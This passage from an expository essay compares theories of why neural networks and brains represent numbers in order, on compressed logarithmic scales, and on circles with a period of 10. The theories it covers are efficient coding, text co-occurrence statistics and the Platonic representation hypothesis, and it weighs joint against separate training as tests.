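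The theorem also assumes that both learners predict the same data, so it doesn't directly cover an image network and a text model. Real networks are not ideal learners either. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* warned that convergence may depend on the biases of the training goal and the learning algorithm. The LSTM and the transformer illustrate this, since both learned number embeddings from the same text but only the transformer's had a readable code for the last digit.

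### Frequency and precision

Efficient-coding theory explains the compressed scale by how often each number occurs. The theory can be illustrated with an inner scale that has a limited length and is equally noisy everywhere, where s(n) is the position of the number n. Where s(n) is steep, neighbouring numbers lie far apart on the scale and are easy to distinguish. The scale is too short for s(n) to be steep everywhere, so the system should be most precise where precision is most useful.

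The simplest rule makes the steepness at n proportional to how often n occurs. The system then uses every stretch of the scale equally often, which lets the scale carry as much information as possible. If frequency falls as 1/n, the position is

s(n) = ∫₁ⁿ (1/x) dx = ln n

On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 to 2 is ln 2, or about 0.69, and so is the distance from 10 to 20. Such a scale predicts Weber's law.

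If frequency falls as 1/n² instead, the same rule gives s(n) = 1 − 1/n. The distance from 1 to 2 is then 0.5, but the distance from 10 to 20 is only 0.05. It would therefore be much harder to tell 20 from 10 than 2 from 1, which would violate Weber's law.

A frequency of 1/n² can still produce a logarithmic scale if the system's goal is instead to minimize its average error. With constant noise on the inner scale, the typical error in judging n is inversely proportional to the scale's steepness at n. The average error is then smallest when the steepness is proportional to the square root of the frequency. The square root of 1/n² is 1/n, which again gives ln n. Steven Piantadosi derived a square-root rule of this kind in 2016 and argued that it explains the logarithmic number scale in people.

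The table compares three goals. The last column uses the frequencies Cacioli measured in web text, which fell roughly as n^−0.77. In that column, a logarithmic scale would give 1 and an evenly spaced scale would give 10.

| What the system keeps small | Steepness proportional to | Frequency that gives ln n | Length of 10 to 20 divided by length of 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | frequency | 1/n | 1.7 |
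| Average error | square root of frequency | 1/n² | 4.1 |
| Average squared error | cube root of frequency | 1/n³ | 5.5 |

All three goals predict compression, but only the first predicts a nearly logarithmic scale from these frequencies. Cacioli says any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression. That range seems too wide, because even under the first rule the ratio in the last column would range from 3.2 to 0.32.

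The theory predicts matching scales for dots and numerals only if small numbers are more common in both, and to a similar degree. It was also originally about brains, where neurons and energy are limited. Cacioli points out that a transformer has no metabolic constraints, so its compressed scale suggests that the statistics of the data may be enough to produce one.

### Regularities in the text

Both lines and circles may also arise from which numbers people write near each other. Fu and colleagues, in their study of convergent evolution, describe work by Karkada and colleagues (2026) on how language models arrange months in a circle. Even word2vec, a simple model that learns from neighbouring words, does this. Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to a symmetry in the text: how often two months occur together depends on how far apart they are in the year, not on which months they are.

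The four seasons illustrate how this works. Suppose the association score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. A model that represents similarity by dot products can reproduce these scores by placing winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons then lie on a circle, although the model was given no explicit information that the year repeats. For longer cycles, the same symmetry produces Fourier features. If a series has two ends, as the years of a century do, and association weakens with distance, the main wave orders the items along a line or curve instead of a closed circle.

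The way people use numbers in text could lead a model to represent them both in order and on a circle with a period of 10. People use numbers of similar size in similar sentences, which would produce the ordering. They also tend to use round numbers with other round numbers, which would group numbers by their last digit and produce the circle. If association depends on ratio, 10 is as closely related to 20 as 100 is to 200, and both pairs are the same distance apart on a logarithmic scale. A model could then learn a compressed scale even if its capacity were unlimited.

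This account uses the same mathematics as the Platonic argument, since both assume that a model learns vectors whose similarity reflects how often things occur together. They differ on where those statistics come from. The circle of months partly reflects the real year, so another modality could reveal it too. The circle with a period of 10 reflects decimal notation, which is a convention. Agreement between models is therefore evidence about the world only when the regularity behind it comes from the world. Shuffling captions, as Gröger and colleagues did, can rule out chance agreement but not agreement that comes from a shared convention. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests researchers should look at how a system uses a representation in tasks before deciding what it represents.

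### What the theories predict for number

| Feature | Where the theories predict it | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Order | In every modality, according to all of them | It appears with dots, beeps and text, but is weak in the human neurons that respond to numerals. |
| Compression | Wherever small numbers are more common, according to efficient coding | It appears with dots, beeps and text, but also in untrained image networks, which never learned how common each number is. |
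| A period of 10 | Only after learning from decimal text or arithmetic, according to the co-occurrence account | It is strong in text models, while most studies with dots used too few numbers to detect it. |
| Properties that don't depend on notation, such as the remainder after division by 7 | In very capable models of any modality, according to the Platonic hypothesis | Probes could read this remainder in DeepSeek-V3 but not in most other text models. |

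Order and compression are poor tests for distinguishing the theories because several theories predict them. In image networks, contrast alone could also produce compression. Changing the training data would be more informative. If an image network learns to reconstruct scenes in which sets of 50 are as common as sets of 5, efficient coding predicts a more even number scale, whereas compression caused by contrast should remain.

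A period of 10 would be a sharper test. Finding it in a network trained only on unlabelled pictures of sets would be strong evidence against the co-occurrence account. Not finding it would be less informative, because the Platonic hypothesis also allows text to contain information that pictures lack. The hypothesis makes a prediction that is easier to refute about properties such as evenness, which apply equally to 12 apples and the numeral 12. As image networks get better at tasks that involve dividing sets into pairs, they should come to represent evenness too.

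### Separate training and joint training

A match between text and images inside one model tests the Platonic hypothesis only indirectly, because joint training gives the two codes other reasons to match. Training on either kind of input adjusts the same later layers, captions pair pictures of three things with the word "three", and the model must answer with the same digits for both. If the hypothesis is right, much of the agreement would have appeared without these influences, but we can test that only by removing them.

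Joint models can show whether text and images use the same directions, which is why Juan and colleagues chose a single model. Two separately trained networks can match only in their geometry, because direction 40 in one has no particular connection with direction 40 in the other. Gemma is a single network, so the finding that its codes match well after a rotation is evidence about how one network organizes its inputs, not about whether separate networks converge.

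Separate systems also differ in how independent they are. Training pushes CLIP's two encoders to agree, and category labels give even image-only networks some input from language. A vision model trained without labels and a model trained only on text are much more independent, and many of the tests with captions used such pairs. But even these models learn from what people chose to photograph and write about. Usama and Chang cite work that identifies overlap in data and tasks as a cause of convergence.

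The distinction between sharing inside a joint model and independent convergence also applies to brains. A monkey's sight and hearing develop together in one brain and often register the same events, so neurons that respond to both sounds and dots are like shared representations in a joint model. Comparing monkeys with crows is closer to a test of independent convergence because their brains evolved separately for a very long time. But similar tuning to dots in the two species is evidence only about the visual code, not about a code shared across the senses.

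If separate systems share a geometry, learning to translate between them should be easy. William Molyneux once asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye shapes they knew only by touch. On this basis, Huh and colleagues predict that the person would fail at first but learn quickly, and they cite a study of children who followed this pattern after gaining sight.

Researchers could measure how many labelled pictures they need to fit a rotation from a vision model's number code to a text model's. If the models already share a geometry, a few pictures should be enough, and an untrained vision model should need more.
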